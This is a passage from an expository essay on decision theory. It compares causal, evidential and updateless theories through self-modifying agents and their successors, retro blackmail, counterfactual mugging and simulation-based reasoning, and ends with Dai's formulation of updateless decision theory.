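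Now suppose the agent missed that chance. At t=3 there are two programs, the agent and its copy, and neither can affect the other. Let p be the probability that the copy will cooperate. The agent expects 2p if it becomes a cooperator, and 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1 if it stays as it is and defects. Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is, so the agent declines to rewrite itself. The copy does the same calculation and also declines, and each gets 1.

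Both agents would have received 2 if they had rewritten themselves, and neither could have done so alone. They run the same program on the same inputs, so their outputs must match, although neither output causes the other. This relation is called logical dependence, and a CDT agent ignores it in its calculation.

At t=1 the agent has to replace both its move in the game and the procedure by which it will make all later choices about rewriting. If it merely planned to cooperate and still used CDT at t=3, it would use its second chance to undo the plan. The example also assumes that the new program cannot tell which of the two players it is. Otherwise, an agent that cared only about its own payoff would write "defect if you are the original, cooperate if you are the copy" and expect a payoff of 3.

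Soares and Fallenstein think that cooperation is still sensible against an inexact copy that will make the same move as the agent 90% of the time. With these payoffs, the expected value is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 for cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 for defecting. A CDT agent at t=3 still defects, because it treats the opponent's move as independent of its own.

A causal decision theorist can defend the refusal at t=3 by imagining an outsider who can reprogram only one of the two players after the copying. The outsider should make that player defect, and Soares and Fallenstein agree. The dispute is over whether the agent at t=3 is in the outsider's position. A CDT agent reasons as though it were, but its decision, unlike the outsider's, is the output of a program that the other player is also running.

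### The drift of the optimization target

At both t=1 and t=3, the agent wants the same thing, a high payoff for itself. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that maximising expected utility does not by itself settle what an agent should do. The agent also needs a method for working out what would happen if it acted differently, and in particular for deciding what to hold fixed. They call the combination of preferences and this method an "optimization target".

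A CDT agent holds fixed whatever its present act cannot cause. At t=1 the copy doesn't exist yet, so its program varies with the agent's choice. At t=3 the copy exists, so the agent holds its program fixed. The agent's preferences have stayed the same, but what it holds fixed has changed, and Soares and Fallenstein call this change drift.

Drift differs from both kinds of conflict described earlier. A person who silences the alarm at six has new preferences, and an agent who refuses a counterfactual mugger has learned how a coin landed. The agent at t=3 has the same values it had at t=1 and has learned nothing new, since it already knew the copying would take place. Its verdict differs only because an event that was in its future is now in its past.

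A CDT agent that foresees the drift will try to prevent it. According to Soares and Fallenstein, CDT requires the agent to rewrite itself so that from then on it always does what would have been best by the causal reasoning available at the time of the rewriting. The new agent does well in all Newcomb-like problems that begin after the rewriting, but as badly as before in those that began earlier.

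Rewriting can therefore stop the drift but not reverse it. Suppose our agent does nothing at t=1 and learns at t=3 that it will face more copies of itself next week. It should immediately rewrite itself to cooperate with next week's copies but still defect against the copy that already exists. It would give up as much as 1 unit of utility to avoid a change that made it cooperate with the existing copy, although at t=1 it would have given up as much to obtain that change.

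### Three moments in counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, the agent can lose its reason to commit either because it can no longer causally affect an event or because it has made an observation. These can happen at different times. Suppose the predictor makes a detailed copy of the agent to use as a model for forecasting its behaviour, and the agent later sees how the coin landed. As before, the predictor asks the agent for $100 if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $1,000, provided that the model pays when told the coin landed heads.

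At one of three moments, someone offers the agent a free and binding commitment to pay on heads. Without it, the agent will refuse to pay. Assume that the model is perfect, that an EDT agent regards its own choice as evidence of what the model does, and that neither agent suspects that it is the model. The table gives the value each agent places on the commitment.

| When the offer comes | CDT | EDT |
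|---|---|---|
| Before the predictor copies the agent | Accepts, +$450 | Accepts, +$450 |
| After the copying, before the agent sees the coin | Declines, −$50 | Accepts, +$450 |
| After the agent sees heads | Declines, −$100 | Declines, −$100 |

In the middle row, a CDT agent treats the model's behaviour as settled. If p is the probability that the model pays, accepting is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × p × 1,000, or 500p − 50, and declining is worth 500p, so the commitment costs the agent $50 on average whatever p is. For an EDT agent, accepting shows that the model pays and declining shows that it doesn't, so accepting is worth $450 and declining is worth $0.

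The EDT agent's answer in that row depends on how accurate it thinks the model is. If accepting raises the probability that the model pays by an amount d, the commitment is worth 500d − 50, so the agent accepts when d is greater than 0.1. An EDT agent that thought the model too crude or too old to reflect its present decision would decline, while the CDT agent declines however accurate the model is.

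The assumption that neither agent suspects it is the model also matters. Suppose the predictor runs the model only if the coin lands tails, and tells the model that it landed heads. An agent that hears "heads" might then be the model. If it assigns this a probability of s and wants the original agent to have money, the expected value of paying is 1,000s − 100(1 − s), which is positive when s exceeds 1/11 (about 9%). This reasoning also works under CDT, because a payment by the model causes the predictor to award the prize. An agent of either kind could then pay even after seeing heads, without any prior commitment.

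Under these assumptions, a CDT agent has to commit itself before the copying, and an EDT agent before it sees the coin. The CDT agent's deadline is much easier to miss, because the copying could have happened years earlier without the agent's knowledge.

### The successor of a CDT agent

"Son of CDT" is the agent that a CDT agent would build or turn itself into. In the usual description, given in Arbital's article *Son of CDT*, this successor acts as if it controls the things that depend logically on its choices and have its creation among their causes. It ignores its influence on anything else. It therefore falls between a CDT agent, which counts only what its present act causes, and a UDT agent, which counts everything that depends logically on its choice.

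In Newcomb's problem, the successor takes one box if the predictor examined the successor's code, but takes both if the predictor examined the original CDT agent's code and used it to work out what successor the agent would write and what that successor would do. Suppose the agent rewrites itself at 7:00. A perfect predictor who read its code at 6:59 foresees the rewrite, but still leaves the opaque box empty because the successor will take both boxes when the prediction is based on the old code.

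The successor counts its influence on a forecast only if the rewriting at 7:00 could have causally affected that forecast, so even a forecast made after 7:00 may not count. Suppose two predictors make their forecasts at noon, one after watching the successor play other games that morning and the other after studying a snapshot of the code from 6:59. The successor counts its influence on the first forecast but not on the second, even if both predictors reach the same conclusions by equally reliable methods. It also ignores any event that happens after 7:00 but too far away for the rewriting to have affected it.

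According to Arbital, any further agents the successor builds will all keep the same dividing line. They will still treat the original rewriting as special, even though nothing about the later problems they face makes it so. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky called the successor "a crippled and inelegant form of TDT". Timeless decision theory (TDT) is his earlier version of FDT.

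### Whether it would build a better one

Some participants in online debates about decision theory reject this description and think a CDT agent would build a successor with no exception for old forecasts. They argue that a CDT agent picks whatever act causes the best results, and that a successor that always takes one box would find more money in its boxes than one that sometimes takes both. They conclude that the CDT agent, since it can cause such a successor to exist, should build the one that always takes one box.

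The problem arises when a CDT agent compares the results of its possible successors. If the predictor made the forecast before 7:00, the agent treats the contents of the opaque box as fixed. The usual argument for taking both boxes then applies, so making an exception for old forecasts appears to gain $1,000.

The argument for the better successor works if the predictor examines the successor when it takes over and fills the box based on what it finds. One proponent recognised having assumed this. But then the rewriting causally affects the prediction, and the usual description of the successor already implies that it will take one box. The two sides disagree only about a predictor who does not examine the agent again after the rewriting, and in that case the CDT agent sees no benefit in dropping the exception.

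Another version of the argument supposes that a predictor reads the code at 6:59 and foresees that the agent will start taking one box at 7:00. The opaque box will then be full, so the argument concludes that the agent has no reason to add an exception. The predictor may indeed foresee this of an agent that rewrites itself in this way. But a CDT agent at 7:00 cannot treat that as a reason to leave out the exception, because the rewriting doesn't cause what the predictor did a minute earlier. An agent that was moved by the correlation would have taken one box from the start and would not be a CDT agent.

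This second exchange ended in a disagreement about which successors are available. The usual description assumes that the agent can dictate its successor's choice in each case. Suppose instead that it can only remain a CDT agent or adopt a general theory that always takes one box. With perfect predictors, the general theory gains $999,000 in each problem with a new forecast and, by the CDT agent's reckoning, loses $1,000 in each problem with an old one. The agent should adopt the general theory unless it expects old forecasts to outnumber new ones by more than 999 to 1. Even an agent that could write an exception for old forecasts might leave it out if writing it cost more than the few thousand dollars it was likely to bring. So a CDT agent could build a fully updateless successor, but only because its options were limited or the exception cost more than it was worth.

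The description also assumes that other parties respond only to what the successor will do. A reader of *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* gave an example in which other parties respond to how it reasons. Someone must submit a program to play a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays each player 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. The other programs use TDT. They can read the submitted code, but each opponent they face is equally likely to be the submission or another TDT program.

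If the submission uses CDT, it will defect. A TDT program can then expect 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates, and the submission gets 6. A submission that used TDT would get only 5. A designer who followed TDT would therefore submit a CDT program. Yudkowsky suggested that the case lies outside the class of problems his claims covered, because the TDT programs do not simply react to the submission's move. He also wondered whether the TDT programs might agree to defect against any CDT submission to discourage designers from submitting one, and he considered it an unsolved question who gets to set such a policy first.

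### What an EDT agent passes on

As the table shows, an EDT agent can still gain by rewriting itself after the predictor has made a copy. But rewriting cannot recover a possibility that the agent's observations have already ruled out, because the agent chooses its successor using its current probabilities, which include everything it has seen. Suppose it sees heads, refuses to pay, and then rewrites itself. The successor will pay the next counterfactual mugger, whose coin it has not yet seen. If the first mugger asks again about the old toss, the successor will refuse, because the original agent had already given tails a probability of zero.

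According to the 2025 post *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, such a successor should do well in the Newcomb-like problems that its parent expected to face, and it is arguably unreasonable to ask for more. The greater concern in the post is that an agent might rewrite itself too early. An EDT agent with unlimited power to change its own code might do so as soon as it is created, when it knows almost nothing, and its successor would be stuck with its poor prior. An agent that has to do a lot of mathematics before it sees a reason to rewrite itself would at least pass on the results, so the theory of agents with limited computing power is relevant to successors.

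Finnveden argues in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that, contrary to what all this suggests, an EDT agent's successor is not an updateless EDT agent whose prior is whatever its parent believed at the time. Finnveden's reason is that the parent's choice of a successor and the successor's later choice may be evidence of different things.

In his example, Alice and Bob each build an agent, and each agent can pay $1 to send $10 to the other agent's builder. Alice can build either an agent that never pays or an updateless EDT agent that uses her prior. Bob has the corresponding options, and Alice thinks he is equally likely to choose either. She is almost certain that two updateless agents would act alike, but she thinks her choice of what to build is no evidence about what Bob builds or what his agent will do.

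Her updateless agent would pay. It reasons that paying makes it almost certain that Bob's agent, if also updateless, pays too, so it values paying at −1 + 0.5 × 10 = $4 and refusing at about $0. Alice, however, thinks the probability b that Bob's agent pays is the same whatever she builds. She therefore expects 10b − 1 dollars from the updateless agent and 10b dollars from an agent that never pays, so she builds the one that never pays.

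Finnveden concludes that an EDT agent's successor cooperates based on its parent's correlations at the time of the rewriting, rather than its own. If Alice thought that building a cooperative agent raised by d the probability that Bob's agent would pay, she would expect to gain 10d − 1 from building one, which would be worthwhile if d was above 0.1. His argument assumes that nobody predicts or observes anyone else's choice. If Alice and Bob could each see what the other had built, the updateless agent could easily be the better choice.

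The successor also keeps learning about those correlations. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Alice and Bob reason in similar ways. If they do, her choice raises the probability that he makes the same choice by 50 percentage points. If they don't, it has no effect. On average, d is only 0.05, so an agent that always paid would lose her $0.50. But an agent that first found out whether she and Bob were similar, and paid only if they were, would gain her 0.1 × (0.5 × 10 − 1) = $0.40, assuming that Bob's agent could find out the same thing. She should be willing to spend up to $0.40 on the investigation. Finnveden makes an exception for news of what Alice herself chose. If her agent took that as given when estimating these correlations, nobody else's choice could be evidence about hers, and there would be no basis for cooperation.

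Whom the successor should help also depends on whether influence runs in only one direction. Finnveden imagines that Alice, Bob and Carol can each spend $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice's choice raises the probability of a matching choice by Bob by 0.5, Bob's does the same for Carol's, and Carol's for Alice's, with no influence the other way. If Alice sends money to Bob, this is evidence that Bob sends money to Carol, which doesn't benefit Alice. If she sends it to Carol, who can influence her, this is evidence that Bob sends money to Alice, who can influence him. Alice's expected gain is then 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50. So an EDT agent in this position wants a successor that helps those who could influence the parent, and that looks for evidence about who they were.

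A commenter on the online essay *in defense of open minded udt* extended the argument to updateless EDT. An updateless agent's later choices may correlate with things that its earlier choices do not, and the earlier agent would prefer the later one to disregard them. If so, even an updateless EDT agent would want to bind its successor. One reply was that the problem disappears if deciding now to do something later has the same correlations as deciding at the time. According to that reply, any proof that an agent would build others like itself needs some such assumption, to rule out environments where outcomes depend on how the agent reaches its policy.

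The commenter agreed that the assumption would be enough but doubted that it usually holds. A programmer might decide what an artificial agent will do, and the superintelligence that agent becomes might make the same decision a thousand years later on a computer the size of Jupiter. The programmer's decision probably correlates mostly with those of other humans and evolved species, and the superintelligence's with those of other superintelligences. By the EDT reasoning above, the programmer would then want to prevent the superintelligence from making sacrifices for cooperation that only its own correlations make worthwhile.

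## Scenarios that began before the agent existed

An agent that foresees a problem with a predictor can often protect itself by committing early. But any commitment comes too late if the event that matters happened before the agent's first decision. For example, a predictor may have read the code or genes from which the agent developed, or someone may have copied the agent before it could act. In the most extreme cases, the agent exists only because of a forecast of what it would do.

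Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, give an example in which the predictor in Newcomb's problem bases the forecast on the agent's DNA at birth. Any commitment the agent makes comes too late to affect that forecast, so a CDT agent should decline to commit to taking one box even on the first day of life. CDT favours the commitment only from a standpoint before the birth, as if the agent could choose its own genes. Similarly, if someone had copied the Prisoner's Dilemma program before it first ran, a CDT agent would have gained nothing by rewriting itself at t=1, just as it gains nothing at t=3.

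These cases also weaken the usual argument for acting as one would have committed to act. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz reports that many of his undergraduates favour taking one box because committing to it would make the million likely, and that they accept the same conclusion when both boxes are transparent. He finds this most convincing if the agent knows in advance that she will face the problem. An agent whose predictor finished work before she was born never had a chance to commit before the prediction. If she should still follow the policy that is best by her prior, it cannot be because she could once have bound herself to it.

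### Retro blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein start from an ordinary blackmail problem. An artificial agent has made a fortune on the stock market. An honest researcher obtains the agent's source code and can use it to predict the agent perfectly. The researcher writes a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. The virus stays dormant for a day after its release, and the agent can stop it only by sending the researcher $100 million. The researcher dislikes risk and will release the virus only when confident that the agent will pay.

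Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An agent that would refuse never receives the demand. A CDT agent can work this out before the researcher obtains its code, and will then bind itself to refuse.

In retro blackmail, the researcher has the agent's original source code, the program as it stood before the agent had decided anything. The agent knows the situation and has a chance to rewrite itself after the researcher gets the code but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher knows about this chance and must work out from the original code whether the agent will take it. Call the rewrite that would make the agent refuse such demands the patch. The agent's losses depend on its own decision and on the decision of the researcher's model of it:

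| | Model applies the patch | Model declines the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Agent applies the patch | No virus, loses nothing | Virus, refuses, loses $150 million |
| Agent declines the patch | No virus, loses nothing | Virus, pays, loses $100 million |

A CDT agent reasons that its decision cannot affect a model built from old code, so it treats the column as fixed. The patch makes no difference in the left column and costs an extra $50 million in the right column. If the agent thinks the model will decline the patch with probability u, applying the patch costs $50 million × u on average, so the agent declines.

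According to Soares and Fallenstein, the agent would decline the patch even before the researcher had seen its original code. Accepting it sooner would not help, because the original code is fixed from the agent's first moment, and anyone who obtains it later can run it and see what it does.

With a perfect predictor, however, the agent and the model always make the same decision. Only the top left and bottom right cells can occur, so an agent that applies the patch loses nothing and one that declines it loses $100 million. An EDT agent takes this into account and applies the patch, because it treats its own acceptance as evidence that the model accepts too. If it never had the chance to apply the patch and finds the virus already released, it pays, just as a CDT agent would.

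A CDT agent may even pay to avoid the patch. Soares and Fallenstein point out that, depending on how one draws the causal graph, the agent can consistently be certain that the model declines. It then expects to lose $150 million with the patch and $100 million without it, so it would pay up to $50 million to avoid the patch. In their example it pays $49 million, which leaves it $1 million better off by its own reckoning. It would lose $149 million in total, paying $49 million to remain open to blackmail and then $100 million to the blackmailer.

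The agent would be right to fear the patch if an outsider installed it by force and the researcher could not have foreseen this. A CDT agent treats its own decision as though an outsider had made it, as it does in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy.

### Why refusing to update is not enough

The agent pays after learning that the virus is out. In ordinary blackmail, refusing to update on that news solves the problem. Soares and Fallenstein describe an updateless form of CDT, which chooses the policy with the best causal consequences according to its prior and then follows it whatever the agent observes. If the agent chooses before the researcher obtains the code, a policy of paying causes the release of the virus and costs $100 million, while a policy of refusing prevents the release and costs nothing, so the agent adopts the policy of refusing.

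In retro blackmail, the same updateless agent pays. Let r be its prior probability that the researcher will release the virus. The researcher decides on the basis of the original code, which the agent's choice of policy cannot affect, so r is the same for both policies. In millions of dollars, they are worth:

pay: r × (−100) + (1 − r) × 0 = −100r

refuse: r × (−150) + (1 − r) × 0 = −150r

Paying is better whenever r is above zero. The agent has not updated and still gives full weight to the possibility that the researcher never releases the virus, but on a causal calculation, refusing doesn't make that possibility more likely.

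The missing factor is logical dependence. If the agent treats one choice as settling both the model's output and its own, the probability of release is 1 if its policy is to pay and 0 if its policy is to refuse. Paying is then worth −$100 million and refusing is worth $0, so the agent refuses.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates the two ingredients using diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects, and the agent's policy and act are separate points. A CDT agent calculates what would happen if an intervention set its act, given what it has observed. An FDT agent calculates what would happen if an intervention set its policy, and leaves out its observations. FDT also counts logical influence, in addition to physical influence.

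When Newcomb's boxes are transparent, a CDT agent takes one box if it doesn't update on its observations, because the prediction depends on its policy even in the physical diagram. Against a twin with the same source code, the agent also needs the logical diagram. In the physical diagram, changing the agent's policy changes only the compiled program on its own machine. In the logical diagram, it changes what the source code compiles to wherever it runs, so the twin's program changes too.

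Updateless CDT therefore succeeds with transparent boxes and fails in retro blackmail, although both problems involve a predictor and an observation. The results differ because the predictor in the transparent-box diagram responds to the agent's current policy, while the retro blackmailer responds to older code that produced both the agent's current policy and the model. Retro blackmail therefore has the same structure as the twin dilemma. If the transparent-box predictor also worked from the original code, updateless CDT would fail there too.

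| Theory | Transparent boxes, predictor responds to present policy | Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin | Retro blackmail, virus already out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Takes both | Defects | Pays |
| Updateless CDT | Takes one | Defects | Pays |
| EDT | Takes both | Cooperates | Pays |
| FDT or UDT | Takes one | Cooperates | Refuses |

EDT has the opposite weakness to updateless CDT. An EDT agent accounts for the connection between its act and the prediction, but it also updates, and Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who exploits this. The agent has invested in a company and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal there, which would cost the agent $150 million. The blackmailer, a perfect predictor, finds out whether there is a scandal and asks for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The message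 explains this rule, so an EDT agent that receives it reasons that paying would show that there is no scandal and refusing would show that there is one. It would rather lose $100 million than $150 million, so it pays.

Under the prior, a policy of paying costs 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million on average, and a policy of refusing costs 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million. A policy of paying does not prevent scandals, and it leads to a demand in the 99.6% of cases where there is no scandal.

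"Never update" is therefore a misleading slogan for UDT. An agent can follow it and still pay the retro blackmailer. The slogan is also stricter than UDT. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the 2009 post that introduced UDT, Wei Dai describes an algorithm that reasons about the programs that might make up its world. On receiving an input, it may find that some of these programs never give it that input and do not depend logically on its output. It can safely ignore them, which has the same effect as updating. In counterfactual mugging, the program for tails contains a prediction of the algorithm's output on the input "heads", so an algorithm that receives "heads" must keep the tails program in its calculation.

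A UDT agent also pays some blackmailers. If the researcher would release the virus whatever the model did, refusing to pay would save nothing and cost an extra $50 million. A more accurate slogan would be that an agent may disregard a possibility only if its choice makes no causal or logical difference there.

A causal decision theorist might avoid logical dependence by judging policies from a time before anyone wrote the code. The designer's choice of program would then cause both the agent's behaviour and the model's. This works for retro blackmail, though it raises the question of whose prior the agent should use. It doesn't work when different people independently write programs that compute the same function, because no single earlier choice caused both.

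### When the agent exists because of a forecast

In *You're in Newcomb's Box*, the pseudonymous writer HonoreDB imagines an agent facing two boxes that each contain $100. She can take both boxes or only box B, and her choice has no further consequences. Before she chooses, she learns that a god called Prometheus designed her. He looked through blueprints for human embryos and created only those he expected to grow into people who would take just box B in this situation. His forecasts were very good but not perfect.

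Under CDT and EDT, she should take both boxes. She already exists, and $200 is better than $100. By the prior, her policy also affects how likely she is to exist. Suppose Prometheus is right 99% of the time, and let n be the value in dollars that she places on never having existed, where existing and receiving nothing counts as zero. Her two policies are worth:

take one: 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × n

take both: 0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × n

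Taking one box is better if n is less than about $99. Anyone who would rather exist than not easily meets that condition. HonoreDB notes that some people fear ceasing to exist but wouldn't mind never having existed, so the calculation requires a judgement about worlds without the agent, which ordinary decision problems never require.

An agent's choice matters even in worlds where she doesn't yet exist, because Prometheus's forecast there depends on what she would do. This is a reply to the objection that people whom Prometheus never created cannot gain or lose by the choice, since they never face it. On that view, an updateless agent should consider only those who do face it, and all of them get more by taking both boxes. An agent's policy also matters in the tails branch of counterfactual mugging, where nobody asks her for money but her policy still determines whether she wins the prize.

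A more basic objection is that someone who knows she exists has no reason to act as if she might not. A reader called ArisKatsaris gave a more extreme case, in which Prometheus creates only people who would choose horrible self-mutilation over a million dollars. He would still take the million, because he already knows that he exists. HonoreDB answers a similar objection by pointing out that the same reasoning favours taking both of Newcomb's boxes when they are transparent and the agent can see the million. Someone who takes only one box in that case already bases her choice on a possibility she can see is not actual, so she needs a further reason to treat her own existence differently.

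The mutilation case shows how much an updateless agent might give up. If we measure the value of each life against never having existed, and Prometheus is 99% accurate, accepting mutilation is the better policy whenever the mutilated life is worth more than 1/99 of the life with the million. An agent who would rather never have existed than live mutilated should refuse even when she decides by her prior. HonoreDB remarks that the same reasoning suggests a way to make an AI want what its creators intended, presumably by building only systems that they expect to comply.

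HonoreDB then replaces Prometheus with natural selection. People exist because their ancestors had genes that led them to reproduce, so anyone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem should apparently try to have as many descendants as possible, sometimes by appalling means. HonoreDB does not accept this conclusion and asks readers to refute the argument.

Some readers replied that a living person already knows that her parents had children, so her own choice can no longer bear on it. That reply relies on updating, so an updateless agent would reject it. A better reply is that evolution makes no forecast and contains no model of a person's reasoning. Her ancestors reproduced whether or not she does. Her genes may affect both her inclinations and her chances of having been born, much as the lesion in the smoking problem causes both cancer and a love of smoking. HonoreDB responded with a predictor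 who fills the box according to what the most similar earlier player did. Such a predictor could give an agent reason to take one box, but only if the earlier player's decision resulted from reasoning close enough to her own, and few people's ancestors decided to have children by reasoning about predictors.

### If the forecast is already fixed

The standard argument for taking both boxes is that doing so guarantees an extra $1,000, and this argument applies to every scenario already under way. On the orthodox view, as Schwarz explains it, the argument holds even when the boxes are transparent, although most people who take both leave with only $1,000. They get less because the predictor offered them less, and nothing they do now can change that.

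Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the agent cannot change the forecast. They compare the agent and an accurate model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly, both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, regardless of their designs or which finishes first. Someone who imagines one calculator giving a different answer should not assume that the other would still give 7,336. Likewise, an FDT agent does not consider scenarios in which her decision procedure's output today differs from the one a competent forecaster found yesterday.

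A critic can object that no choice alters a mathematical fact, such as what a given program outputs on a given input. But if the agent is a deterministic program, its act is as fixed as the forecast. Soares and Fallenstein point out that such a program will take exactly one of its options, so any theory that compares them must describe situations that will not occur. CDT and FDT agents both imagine a different act, but only the FDT agent imagines the forecast changing with it. CDT has the advantage of a fairly well-developed mathematics of causal intervention, whereas FDT relies on logical counterfactuals, for which Soares and Fallenstein conceded in 2014 that nobody had a satisfactory formal account.

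Some philosophers try to avoid the dispute by holding that updateless theories identify the best policy while CDT and EDT identify the best act, and that both answers can be correct. The essay *coherent care* argues against this reconciliation. The reconciliation also gives little help to an agent that has just received the blackmail message, because the agent must either pay or refuse.

The objection is hardest to resist when the agent can see the forecast and acting as if it were different would be fatal. The post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* discusses a case in which an agent sees a live bomb in the left of two boxes and can take the right one for a small fee. The predictor put the bomb there only if it forecast that she would take the right box on seeing a bomb, and it errs once in a trillion trillion times. She is the last person in the universe and will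 never face another predictor. Under FDT, she should take the left box. Judged by the prior, this is an excellent policy, because people who follow it almost never find a bomb and never pay the fee. But if she follows it after seeing the bomb, the predictor has made one of its rare errors and she dies.

With a perfect predictor, an agent that would refuse retro blackmail never sees the virus, so refusing costs it nothing. With an imperfect predictor, some agents that refuse will see the virus and lose $150 million. Suppose the researcher predicts correctly with probability q and releases the virus whenever they predict that the agent will pay. In millions of dollars, an agent that pays loses 100q on average and one that refuses loses 150 × (1 − q), so refusing is better if q is above 0.6.

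That threshold also bears on the objection that such predictors are too rare to matter. The researcher gains $100 million if the agent pays and loses $150 million if it doesn't, so even a risk-neutral researcher would release the virus only if more than 60% confident that the agent would pay. Anyone who can forecast well enough to make the scheme worthwhile is therefore probably accurate enough, or nearly accurate enough, to make refusing the better policy.

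People seldom meet good predictors of their choices. MacDermott and colleagues expect AI systems to meet them more often, because others can copy or inspect a system's code or its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of programmers who can predict with 90% accuracy whether their system will cooperate with them. They add that anyone with an agent's original code could place the agent in a problem that began in its past. How often this would happen depends partly on whether the agent pays, since paying gives people a reason to obtain its code.

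### The agent that might be a simulation

An agent that updates and cares only about causal consequences may still behave the same way if it suspects that it is the predictor's simulation. In counterfactual mugging, for example, this suspicion may give it a causal reason to give up money. Cooper and colleagues credit the idea to several earlier writers, including Aaronson in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005). In Newcomb's problem, taking one box in the simulation causes the predictor to supply the million. An agent that gives equal probability to being real and being simulated should therefore expect taking one box to be better by 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500.

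The same reasoning can defeat a retro blackmailer. Suppose the researcher simulates the agent once, just after it receives the demand, and the simulation cares about the real agent's money. An agent that expects to pay will receive the demand once in the simulation and once in reality, so it gives each a probability of one half. Refusing saves $100 million if the agent is the simulation and costs an extra $50 million if it is real. The agent should therefore refuse, which gains $25 million on average. An agent that expects to refuse can infer that it is the simulation, because the researcher would never send it a real demand.

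The argument fails unless the simulation cares about the real agent's money. If it cares only about itself and expects the researcher to switch it off in a moment, it gains nothing by refusing.

Cooper and colleagues ask how generally this approach recovers the best prior policy, meaning the one with the best expected outcome when the agent counts everything that depends on the policy. They use generalised thirding, under which the agent's probability of being in a situation is proportional to the number of times it expects to be in it. Suppose Newcomb's predictor tosses a coin, fills the opaque box at random on heads, and simulates the agent on tails, which makes it 75% accurate. There is a real agent either way and a simulation only on tails, so the agent assigns a probability of 1/3 to being the simulation. Taking one box is then better by about $332,667 in expectation.

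Their results depend on how the predictor's behaviour changes as the agent varies the probability of each act. If this relationship is differentiable, they show how to assign probabilities so that CDT permits every policy that is best by the prior. This doesn't require any actual simulation. The agent gives weight to being any part of the world whose behaviour depends on its policy, in proportion to how sensitive that part is to the policy. If the relationship is continuous but not differentiable at some points, the agent can still approach a best policy through a series of increasingly accurate simulation models.

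CDT may also permit bad policies. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora, who decides twice without remembering the first time and must cooperate both times for it to count as cooperation. Dorothea thinks Theodora's choices depend on her own as if Theodora ran three simulations of her each time and usually followed the majority. She therefore gives a probability of 6/7 to being one of the simulations. Her best policy is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, which gives her an expected utility of about 2.19. CDT permits this policy, but it also permits her to defect every time, which gives her about 2.08, or to cooperate with a probability of about 0.36, which gives her about 1.68 and is the worst policy available to her.

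The approach can fail altogether if a tiny change in the agent's policy makes the predictor's behaviour change abruptly. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one such problem, CDT rules out the only optimal policy, whichever reasonable assignment of probabilities the agent uses. They call an assignment reasonable if the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, recognises that its act affects what that copy does, and gives no probability to being in a situation that cannot occur.

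It can also fail when the agent and its simulation cannot randomise independently. In another of their examples, the agent can pay $1 for one of two boxes or decline both. The predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in the box that the simulation does not take, or in a random box if the simulation declines. If the agent and the simulation always act alike, any box the agent buys is empty, so the best policy is to decline. But an agent that expects to decline believes that each box has an even chance of holding $3. If it is real, it seems to gain $0.50 on average by buying one, and if it is the simulation, buying one costs it nothing. Under CDT, it should therefore buy a box if it gives any probability to being real, so CDT never permits the best policy.

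Even where the mathematics works, the beliefs it requires can be hard to accept. If twins play a Prisoner's Dilemma in shoes of different colours, each can tell which twin she is by looking down. Cooper and colleagues point out that an agent may then miss the best policy if she rules out being anyone who sees something different. They therefore allow her to give weight to being someone with different observations, so she no longer fully updates on what she sees. A predictor who works from DNA may never simulate anyone, in which case the agent would have to give some probability to being part of the predictor's genetic analysis in order to take one box on causal grounds.

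## Choosing a whole policy from the prior

An agent that suspects it is a simulation can sometimes arrive at the policy that is best according to its prior by adjusting its beliefs about where it is. A UDT agent chooses that policy directly from its prior. It does the same calculation whether the predictor finished its prediction this morning or before anyone wrote the agent's code.

### What the agent computes

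In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai describes the agent as a program that receives one string of data and must return another. The input contains everything the agent remembers and perceives. The agent has a utility function over the possible histories of the world. It also has what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that estimates how likely each history would be if the program returned a given output on a given input. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the calculation as a formula:

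EU of output Y on input X = the sum, over all histories E, of M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

Here M is the probability that the subroutine assigns to the history and U is the history's utility. The agent returns the output with the highest sum.

The input X determines which of the program's responses the subroutine varies. It does not remove any histories from the sum, so in counterfactual mugging the expected value of paying is still $450 after the agent receives "heads". The formula specifies how an agent should use the subroutine's estimates, but Dai did not explain how to build the subroutine, and he called the handling of mathematical uncertainty an open problem.

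*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses a shorter notation for this theory, now called UDT 1.0, and for UDT 1.1, the version Dai replaced it with in a 2010 post. E(U | …) is the expected utility under the agent's prior, assuming what follows the bar.

UDT 1.0: on observing o, take the action a with the highest E(U | I do a on observing o)

UDT 1.1: find the policy π with the highest E(U | my policy is π), and on observing o do what π assigns to o

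An EDT agent maximises E(U | I observe o and do a). Conditioning on "I observe o" gives every history without that observation a probability of zero. The statement "I do a on observing o" describes one entry in the agent's policy, so it can be true in histories where the agent observes something else.

The UDT 1.1 calculation doesn't use the agent's current observation. McAllister points out that an agent could therefore do it once, remember the best policy, and look up its actions from then on.

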